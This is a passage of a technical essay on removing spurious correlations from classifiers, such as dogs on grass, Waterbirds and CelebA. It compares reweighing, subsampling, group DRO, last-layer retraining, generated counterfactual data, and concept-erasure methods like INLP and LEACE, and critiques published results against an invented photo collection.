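The weight W equals 1 / lift. Multiplying the observed share of a combination, P(concept, class), by W gives P(concept) × P(class), so concept and class are independent in the weighted data. The overall shares of the concept and of the class don't change.

| Combination | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, grass | 1,600 | 0.625 | 1,000 |
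| Cat, grass | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Dog, no grass | 3,400 | 1.18 | 4,000 |
| Cat, no grass | 4,600 | 0.87 | 4,000 |

Training multiplies the penalty for each wrong prediction by the photograph's weight, so misclassifying a cat on a lawn carries four times the penalty of misclassifying a dog on a lawn. For learning methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample with the totals in the last column, repeating some examples and dropping others. Neither method helps with the frisbee, because there is no photograph of a cat with a frisbee to weight or repeat.

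One test of these methods used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting the column for sex left the gap at 16.7 points, because other columns, such as one that recorded "husband" or "wife", carried the same information. Resampling the data by repeating or dropping records closest to the decision boundary lowered the gap to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing reduced the gap less.

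Equal prediction rates are the wrong aim for grass, because dogs really are more common on grass in the invented collection. They are a reasonable aim when the labels themselves may be unfair. Kamiran and Calders show that a perfect classifier forced to equalise its prediction rates loses accuracy equal to the gap between them times the share of the smaller group. For grass that is 0.375 × 0.2, or 7.5 percentage points. Reweighing changes the training data and doesn't force the rates to be equal, so a classifier that recognises muzzles can stay perfect. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and concept where the classifier does worst, is therefore a better test of debiasing here than equal prediction rates.

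### The outdoor photographs after reweighing

Weights that balance grass don't balance the setting. These are the weighted totals for the outdoor photographs:

| Outdoors | Dogs | Cats | Share of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| No grass | 1,882 | 348 | 84% |
| All | 2,882 | 1,348 | 68% |

Before reweighing, 80% of outdoor photographs showed dogs, with or without grass. After reweighing, 68% do, and outdoor photographs with grass are less likely to show dogs than those without, with an odds ratio of 0.18. Reweighing divides the odds ratio in every subset by the overall odds ratio, which was 5.4. The outdoor odds ratio was already 1, so reweighing overcorrects it. A classifier trained on these weights could learn that outdoor animals are dogs unless there is grass, and would then mislabel the 400 outdoor cats without grass.

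Weighting by setting works better. Outdoor dogs get a weight of 0.625, outdoor cats 2.5, indoor dogs 1.67 and indoor cats 0.71. Grass has no association with dogs within each setting, so the weighted data also has 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats on grass, and the odds ratio for grass outdoors stays at 1. An analyst who computes the adjusted odds ratio first will know to balance the setting.

The choice of subgroups matters in real data too. On four datasets, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that resampling by some subgroups improved on the baseline, while resampling by others lowered worst-group accuracy. Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sebra* how one shortcut can hide another. If the cows in a training set stand on grass in daylight and the camels in a desert at night, a network first learns the background. If the photographs it can classify by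 background are removed, it learns the lighting, and only after that the animals.

### Groups of equal size

Group balancing goes further than reweighing by making every combination of class and concept equally common. Subsampling does this by cutting every group to the size of the smallest. In the invented collection, that would keep 400 photographs from each group and discard 8,400 in total.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares these simple methods with more elaborate ones on four datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Waterbirds consists of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match. In MultiNLI, negation correlates with contradiction, and in CivilComments, mentions of identity groups correlate with toxicity. The elaborate method in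 the table, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), shifts weight during training towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
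| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 pictures, so subsampling every group to that size kept only 224 of the 4,795 pictures. This still beat ordinary training on the full set. Subsampling only the classes did worse than ordinary training, with a mean of 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that it discarded too many pictures from groups that were already small.

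MultiNLI is the exception. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain the negation words, so a model has to learn other cues anyway. Making the groups equal in size would leave about 9,100 of 206,000 pairs, which is a lot of data to lose to remove a shortcut that seldom applies. Group DRO can address the same shortcut without discarding data.

Reweighting and subsampling can affect a large network differently, although they look equivalent in theory. The network can use grass to classify most photographs and memorise the few cats on lawns individually. Once it makes no errors on the training data, multiplying the penalty for an error has little effect. In a linear model without regularisation (limits on how closely a model may fit its training data), the final boundary depends on the examples nearest to it and not on their weights, but discarding examples can still move it. When Idrissi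 and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites an earlier study with the same pattern. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, discarding data to balance the groups helps when extreme examples are common.

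### Average accuracy and more recent results

Cats on grass make up 4% of the invented collection. Raising accuracy on them from 40% to 90% would add only 2 percentage points to average accuracy, and a loss of 2.1 points on the other photographs would cancel the gain. A method can greatly improve accuracy on the worst group while average accuracy stays the same or falls.

Idrissi and colleagues didn't report average accuracy, but *SAGE* (2026) gives both figures for three established methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally, then refits only its last layer on held-out data with groups of equal size. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong.

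| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |

On Waterbirds, DFR nearly closes the gap between the worst group and the average. On CelebA, group DRO beats DFR slightly on the worst group and by 2.6 points on average. Retraining the last layer on balanced data is therefore still competitive, and it takes little compute. Equal group weights may not be the best choice, though. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learned a weight for each example, with total weights that differed between groups, and beat DFR by an average of 1.0 point over four datasets.

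Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why refitting the last layer sometimes helps even when nobody has balanced the held-out data. They first suspected a geometric property of trained networks, but their experiments didn't support it. Refitting gave no improvement when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, and a large one when the proportions were more equal. They conclude that variants without group labels work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. One of these, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

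exp(−γp) / (number of examples in its class),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and the analyst chooses γ. The invented grass classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 for cats on grass and 0.575 for other cats. With γ = 4, a cat on grass would get exp(4 × 0.375) = 4.5 times the weight of another cat. Equal groups would require 11.5 times.

Debiasing without any group labels is harder. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the training settings and stopping point for every method they tested. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10 and 24 points. *SAGE* lists a worst-group accuracy of only 40.6% for JTT on CelebA without such labels, half the figure in the table. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) confirms that simple balancing remains competitive, but in its setting with 12 classes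 and 12 image styles, none of the methods without group information significantly beat ordinary training on any of eight datasets.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They train one network to learn the easiest cues and a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained, then select training images based on how difficult each image is for the two networks. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds, selected without group labels, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points.

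Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For DFR on MetaShift, a set of pictures of animals in different surroundings, *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports 81.4%, even though its comparison used no subgroup annotations. The data splits or the starting networks probably differed.

### Generating the missing pictures

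Adding photographs of cats on grass avoids both discarding data and giving a few pictures large weights. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, automate this with a method called ConBias. It builds a graph whose nodes are classes and concepts and whose links record how many pictures contain each linked pair. It looks for cliques, sets of concepts that are all linked to one another, such as beach and ocean. For every clique that occurs with all the classes, it counts the pictures in each class that contain the clique and generates enough new ones to make the counts equal. An image generator draws the new background, and the original object goes on top unchanged.

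For grass alone, ConBias would add 1,200 cat images. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car, and on COCO-GB, which tests for gender bias. In the table, "balanced" means a test set with equal groups, and "reversed" means one where the usual combinations don't hold, such as land birds on water. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

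| Training | Waterbirds, balanced | Waterbirds, reversed | UrbanCars, balanced | UrbanCars, reversed | COCO-GB, balanced | COCO-GB, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.1 | 44.9 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 51.9 |
| With ConBias | 77.9 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 51.4 |

The gains on the first two datasets were large. On COCO-GB, adding 260 images produced no clear gain. Adding more helped up to about 1,000 images, after which accuracy fell, perhaps because generated images differ from real ones.

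The baseline was weak, however. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on Waterbirds reached at least 85.5% in every group, well above the 69.3% that ConBias achieved on the reversed combinations. Both teams used a ResNet50, but Idrissi and colleagues tuned its settings with group labels, which accounts for some of the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues don't compare ConBias with subsampling to 224 pictures, which would have been a useful comparison.

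The evidence for using cliques is also mixed. On UrbanCars, generating pictures for combinations of concepts gave 53.2% on the reversed test, compared with 51.3% for one concept at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues say that ConBias had the smallest drop in accuracy when both the background and the object were unusual, but their table shows a larger drop for ConBias (41.4 points) than for balancing the backgrounds alone (38.0 points).

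Comparing raw counts can make bias worse when classes differ in size. With the 45,000 extra cats, 4,000 cats and 1,600 dogs would be on grass, so ConBias would add 2,400 dogs on grass to match. The odds ratio between grass and dog would then rise from 5.4 to 13.5, unless pictures added for other concepts offset the increase. Comparing the share of each class that shows grass would avoid this.

### Rewriting text to break the link

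Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT generate counterfactual texts to balance the labels for each concept. For example, if most reviews that mention food were positive, one would add negative reviews about food. They report that this worked better than removing words.

Román Jaimes applied the idea to the SNLI sentence pairs, starting from the phrases that his log-frequency score ranked highest. A language model edited the first sentence of a pair to change the label and left the second sentence, which contained the phrase, unchanged. For instance, adding "inside" to a description of two boys on a trampoline turned "The boys are outside" from a correct inference into a contradiction. Two language models had to approve each edit.

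He then trained a model further on pairs of original and edited examples. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model labels both examples correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on original data | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edited pairs | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Mixed with other original data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Adding a fresh random sample of the original data to each round of training preserved most of the accuracy without reducing the gain. But the test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, and from some of the same phrases, so the model may have partly learned the style of the edits. The edits also never produce the neutral label. Neutral pairs are a third of SNLI but only a sixth of the edited collection, and a model could improve its consistency a little by predicting "neutral" less often. Edits towards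 all three labels would remove this new association.

### Rare combinations and wrong labels

Suppose that only 4 of the 2,000 photographs with grass showed cats. Reweighing would give each of the four a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 250. What the classifier learned about cats on grass would then depend on four animals, and one wrong label or odd camera angle could change it. The effective sample size expresses this loss:

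(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

A weighted average over those 2,000 photographs is about as unstable as an unweighted average over 16. Subsampling to equal groups has a similar problem, as it would keep only 4 photographs per group. In Waterbirds, reweighing would give each of the 56 pictures in the smallest group a weight of 14.7. Kappiyath and colleagues make a related objection, that upweighting makes poor use of the variety in the training data.

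Errors in the concept labels also carry over into the weights. Take a detector that finds 80% of the grass and wrongly reports grass in 10% of the other photographs. Weights based on its labels would make detected grass independent of dog, so checking the balance with the same detector would reveal no problem. But dogs would still make up 70% of the photographs that really show grass, down from 80%, and the odds ratio between real grass and dog would be 2.8.

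*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a better result. Its method flags about twice as many pictures as there are minority pictures in Waterbirds, yet rebalancing on these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one or two points. The paper argues that false alarms matter less than missed examples, because extra weight on an ordinary picture does little harm. However, this was a single run on one dataset, and false alarms can do harm. If the grass detector missed nothing but kept its 10% false alarms, it would flag 860 cats instead of 400, and dogs would still make up 64% of the photographs with grass after rebalancing.

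### Is balance enough, and can there be too much?

Tianlu Wang and colleagues showed in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019) that image classifiers can amplify gender even after training on data in which the labels are balanced between men and women. The outdoor photographs suggest how this can happen, since balancing one labelled concept leaves the concepts linked to it unbalanced. Balancing those as well requires labels for them. Incomplete balancing can still help the worst-served group, as it did in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, but Waterbirds is weaker evidence for this because researchers planted a single background cue in it and labelled that cue correctly. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets.

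Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing everything removes useful signal. This applies to photographs too, although a shortage of data would be the first problem. Ten yes-or-no concepts and two classes make 2,048 groups, so the invented collection would average fewer than five photographs per group, and many groups would be empty. If the muzzle were one of the ten concepts, balancing it would also remove the best evidence that an animal is a dog.

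Supporters of balancing can answer that they only balance concepts that a person has judged spurious. This leaves the muzzle's association with the class intact, but it doesn't preserve the useful defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky want to keep. Someone who knew only the setting could identify 74% of the animals in the invented collection, but only half after the setting was balanced. If new photographs came from the same parks and living rooms, knowing how the setting relates to the animal would help identify blurred or half-hidden animals. It would cause mistakes in a place where cats are often photographed in parks.

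## Debiasing by removing a concept from the representation

Balancing the data requires a concept label for every training photograph and enough photographs that break the usual pattern, such as cats on grass. An alternative is to remove the concept from the model's activations. The model's later layers, or a new classifier, then have to recognise dogs without that concept. A few dozen examples of grass may be enough to find the direction to remove, but the result depends on whether that direction represents only grass.

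### Subtracting one direction

The simplest method is projection. It subtracts from an activation vector x its component along the concept vector c:

x′ = x − [(x · c) / (c · c)] c.

In the two-activation layer used earlier, the first activation is 1 for outdoor photographs, the second is 1 for photographs with grass, and the grass vector is (0.6, 0.8). An outdoor photograph with grass has activations (1, 1), and their dot product with the grass vector is 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along the grass vector.

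Projection also shortens every direction that overlaps with the concept vector. If the direction that separates dogs from cats has a cosine of k with that vector, it keeps √(1 − k²) of its length. At a cosine of 0.6 it keeps 80%, and at 0.9 only 44%. Suppose the average dog and the average cat are three standard deviations apart along the class direction, and the activations have the same normal spread in every direction. At a cosine of 0.6, projection would lower the accuracy of the best linear classifier from 93.3% to 88.5%. The lost accuracy may have come from the grass behind the dogs or from muzzle features that happen to share the direction, and the cosine is the same in both cases.

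A concept vector that includes a second concept can do more harm. Suppose a classifier predicts "dog" whenever the first activation is above 0.5, so it uses only the setting and is right on 74% of the invented collection. After projection, the first activation is 0.16 for outdoor photographs with grass and 0.64 for those without. The classifier now predicts "cat" for every animal on grass, and its accuracy falls to 62%. The projection was meant to remove grass, but it made the classifier depend on grass for the first time. Projecting out the relative concept vector (0, 1), computed from outdoor photographs with and without grass, would have left the classifier's predictions unchanged.

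### ESCAPE's debiasing experiment

Ahn and colleagues applied projection only to the training images with the highest combined scores for a concept. For comparison, they applied it to randomly chosen images. The classifiers distinguished cats from dogs, women from men in CelebA, and trains from aeroplanes in Pascal VOC.

| Concept and class | Images changed | Fall in disparity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After changing random images |
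|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed cats and dogs: grass, dog | 200 | 50.7% | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.915 (200 images) |
| Skewed cats and dogs: person, dog | 100 | 13.0% | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.915 (200) |
| Original cats and dogs: grass, dog | 400 | 10.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.878 (200) |
| Original cats and dogs: cage, cat | 200 | 12.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.878 (200) |
| CelebA: smiling, female | 300 | 19.7% | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.900 (300) |
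| CelebA: eyeglasses, male | 600 | 41.7% | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.900 (300) |
| Pascal VOC: straight lines, aeroplane | 50 | 49.6% | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.811 (50) |

Accuracy rose in all seven rows, by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, and fell slightly in all four random comparisons. This consistency is encouraging, but the gains are small, and Ahn and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor intervals. On 1,000 test photographs, a gain of 0.7 points means 7 more photographs classified correctly. If the new classifier corrected 20 errors and made 13 new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Oddly, the classifier trained on skewed data also started with the higher accuracy, 0.918 compared with 0.880. Unless the test photographs differed, this suggests accuracy varies between training runs by more than any of the gains.

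The random comparison shows that changing arbitrary images doesn't help, but in two rows the random set was only half the size of the treated set. Removing a random direction from the same grass images would have shown whether the grass direction mattered or only the choice of images.

Ahn and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy either. In a collection like the invented one, an overall gain of 1.4 points could come entirely from a 35-point rise for cats on grass, or entirely from the other photographs.

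The worst group may not have gained much, because the tool selects images by their concept score, apparently regardless of class. If it removed grass from half of the invented grass photographs, in the same proportion of dogs to cats, 800 dogs and 200 cats would still have grass. The difference between the classes would halve, but 80% of the remaining grass photographs would still show dogs, and the odds ratio would fall only from 5.4 to 4.6. Removing grass from 1,200 of the dog photographs and none of the cat photographs would leave 400 of each with grass, and an odds ratio of 1.

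The table's "fall in disparity" comes from a score that Ahn and colleagues call the remaining bias ratio. They describe it as starting at 1 and decreasing as the tool changes more images, but the printed formula is

1 − (disparity after − disparity before) / disparity before.

If disparity fell from 960 to 480, the printed formula would give 1.5, so the ratio rises as disparity falls. Changing the first minus sign to a plus gives 0.5, which fits the description. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the tool's chart shows the ratio decreasing.

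Even the correct ratio is not independent evidence of debiasing, because projection gives every changed image a cosine of exactly 0 with whatever vector it removes. The images that scored highest for "cage" included tiles and leashes, so projection may have removed a grid pattern and left other traces of cages. The score would fall just as far in that case. A better test would use a new concept vector from other examples, or measure accuracy on new photographs of cats on grass. Parent and colleagues did a similar check when they removed the black-and-white direction from a query and counted the grey pictures at the top of the new ranking.

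### Repeated projection

Removing a single probe's direction usually leaves traces of the concept, because several directions can each partially predict it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) therefore introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until new classifiers do little better than chance.

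Two rounds of INLP would remove all the information in the small layer. The first classifier could detect grass perfectly from the second activation, which INLP would then remove. The next classifier could still use the setting. If half the photographs contained grass, it would be right on 87.5% of them by answering "grass" only for outdoor photographs, so INLP would remove the setting too.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gives some weight to other features even when conditions make it as easy as possible to learn only the concept's own. Removing the probe's direction can therefore damage core features, and each further round of removal adds to the damage. The false-positive probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that this mixing of features is common in image classifiers.

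A single well-chosen projection can replace many rounds of INLP. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) project out the difference between the average vectors with and without the concept. On word embeddings, this projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of how strongly word vectors associate groups of words.

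### What LEACE guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain why the averages are the right target. They prove that no linear predictor can detect a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activations with and without the concept are equal. The proof covers every convex loss, including the usual training losses. With such a loss, a linear predictor can't do better on the individual examples than it would if each example were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, those replacements are all identical, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

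Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. It subtracts the overall mean and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. It then projects out the direction linked to the concept and reverses the first two steps. In the small layer, the results are:

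| Photograph | Original | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, grass | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) | (0.40, 0.20) |
| Outdoors, no grass | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) | (1.15, 0.20) |
| Indoors, no grass | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.20) |

A quarter of the photographs without grass are outdoors, so under LEACE their average first activation is 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.40, the same as for photographs with grass. The mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.46 for plain projection. LEACE would still cause errors in the fixed setting classifier, because 0.40 is below its threshold of 0.5. Retraining the classifier could lower the threshold to 0.3 and restore its 74% accuracy.

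LEACE's gentler edit matters in large models. To remove parts of speech from one layer of BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE harmed them most at layer 11. An analyst who used INLP could mistake damage to other information for evidence that the model relies on the concept. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

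The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit LEACE. New data have slightly different averages, so some linear trace of the concept may return. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe's failure on the fitting data is no evidence of successful erasure, because the formula makes it fail.

### Grass after erasure

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. In the table, every photograph with grass has the activations (0.40, 0.20) and no other photograph does, so a nearest-neighbour search would find all of them. If LEACE edits a middle layer, the nonlinear layers after it could also identify these photographs. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

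Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already found such traces in word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They examined two debiasing methods that substantially reduced gender bias by the methods' own definition. However, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and they could recover it from those distances. For example, two occupations that mostly employ women may have similar vectors for many reasons. Removing one gender direction leaves them close together, so the stereotype of one helps predict that of the other. A low score along the removed direction is therefore weak evidence that the bias is gone. This is consistent with the later LEACE proof, which covers only linear predictors.

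### Erasing a concept that goes with the class

He and colleagues identify a conflict that arises even for linear classifiers. In the invented photographs, a score of 1 for every dog and 0 for every cat would average 0.8 over those with grass and 0.425 over the rest. After LEACE removes grass, every linear score must have the same average in both sets, so no linear classifier can score every dog 1 and every cat 0.

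Suppose a linear score still separates dogs from cats by one point, both with and without grass. To equalise the average scores of photographs with and without grass, it must score every animal on grass 0.375 points lower than the same kind of animal without grass. This makes errors less likely for cats on grass and more likely for dogs on grass. Equalising the averages is the wrong aim for the same reason that forcing equal prediction rates is. The shift also leaves grass detectable among photographs of the same kind of animal.

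Belrose and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT. They used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they compared the share of women and the share of men classified correctly, and combined the differences into one gap.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
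|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting brought back most of the gap, although no linear classifier could detect gender across all the biographies. LEACE equalises the average scores of women and men overall, but female and male nurses can still get different scores.

He and colleagues propose a version that equalises the averages within each class instead. For two classes it removes at most two directions, which would leave nothing in the small layer but has little effect on the 768 dimensions of the image models they used. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the class and the chest tube used to treat it as the concept. The odds ratio between the two is about 60 in those data. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost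 to LEACE, and tubes were not much easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. They were studying privacy in shared medical data, so the result doesn't show how much the method would help a worst-served group.

Fitting ordinary LEACE to reweighed data should also reduce the conflict. If the weights make grass and dog independent, the averages with and without grass contain the same mix of animals. Reweighing requires concept labels, but only for the data used to fit LEACE.

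### Suppressing concepts that the model's errors reveal

All the methods above need someone to name the concept. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) instead looks for it in a trained model's mistakes. The method cuts the images that the model assigns to a class into patches and factorises the patches' activations into about ten recurring concepts. For each misclassified image, it then moves the activations in the direction that would correct the error. A concept gets a high bias score if this step tends to add it to missed members of the class and remove it from images wrongly assigned to the class.

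They subtract the flagged concepts from the activations of new images and rescale each activation to its original length, without retraining the model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over ten runs.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| Flagged concepts suppressed | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| As many random concepts suppressed | 43.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

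The gain on Waterbirds is convincing, and average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, the random comparison varies too much to show that the choice of concepts mattered. Both results are far below the 88% to 93% that refitting the last layer on balanced data achieves, but that method requires group labels and changes the model.

The score assumes that images the model misses still show the core concepts of their class. A dog facing away from the camera doesn't show its muzzle, and correcting the error might add "muzzle", which would then look like a bias. Something similar may have happened on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and one flagged concept consisted of patches of blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think the concept represents hair length or shape, which would be a clue to gender. On coloured digits, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2%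 to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the concepts. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape were too entangled to separate. Suppression also lowered the worst-group accuracy of a model trained on unbiased digits, from 88.3% to 82.4% or less, so it is risky without evidence that the model is biased.

### Learning what to remove during training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also work without concept labels, but they rescale each activation separately instead of removing a direction. They divide each class into typical images and images that lie closer to another class's average, then use the midpoint of the two groups' averages as a target. If this separated the animals on grass from the rest, the target for the grass activation would be 0.5 for both dogs and cats, and grass would no longer distinguish them. The division works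 only if the spurious concept is strong enough to move images closer to the wrong class's average. They report that worst-group accuracy improved by about 20% on average over ordinary training.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, June 2026) presents a more elaborate method, which achieved worst-group accuracies of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. An image-generating model first splits each picture into concepts. A simple classifier then learns the classes from these concepts, and the method treats the concepts that most influence the classifier as probable biases. It uses them to label each training image, for example as having a land or water background.

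The method then trains two branches of a network, one to predict the class and one to predict the mined label. Cross-projection removes from each branch's activations the directions that the other branch's classifier uses. The method trains both branches with group DRO, using further groups from a second set of automatic labels produced by an earlier method, XRM.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the components separately. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

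| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| Mined labels | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Mined labels, cross-projection | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| Mined labels, XRM labels | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| Mined labels, XRM labels, cross-projection | 90.8 | 91.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the mined XRM labels, before any projection. Adding the second branch and cross-projection to a model trained with these labels raised the result by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on CelebA. Without the labels, the same addition lowered the Waterbirds result by 2.3 points, although that is within the variation between runs. The experiment always adds the second branch and the projection together, so it can't show how much the projection contributes on its own.

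The comparison with earlier methods is also uneven. Zhao and colleagues took most of the competing results from the original papers, some of which used different networks. They chose the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which normally requires group labels, even though training doesn't use them. Another weakness is that the rule for mining concepts selects those that most influence the prediction. In Waterbirds the background is an easy cue to learn, but if muzzles were the easiest way to recognise dogs in another dataset, the rule could select the muzzle as the bias to remove.
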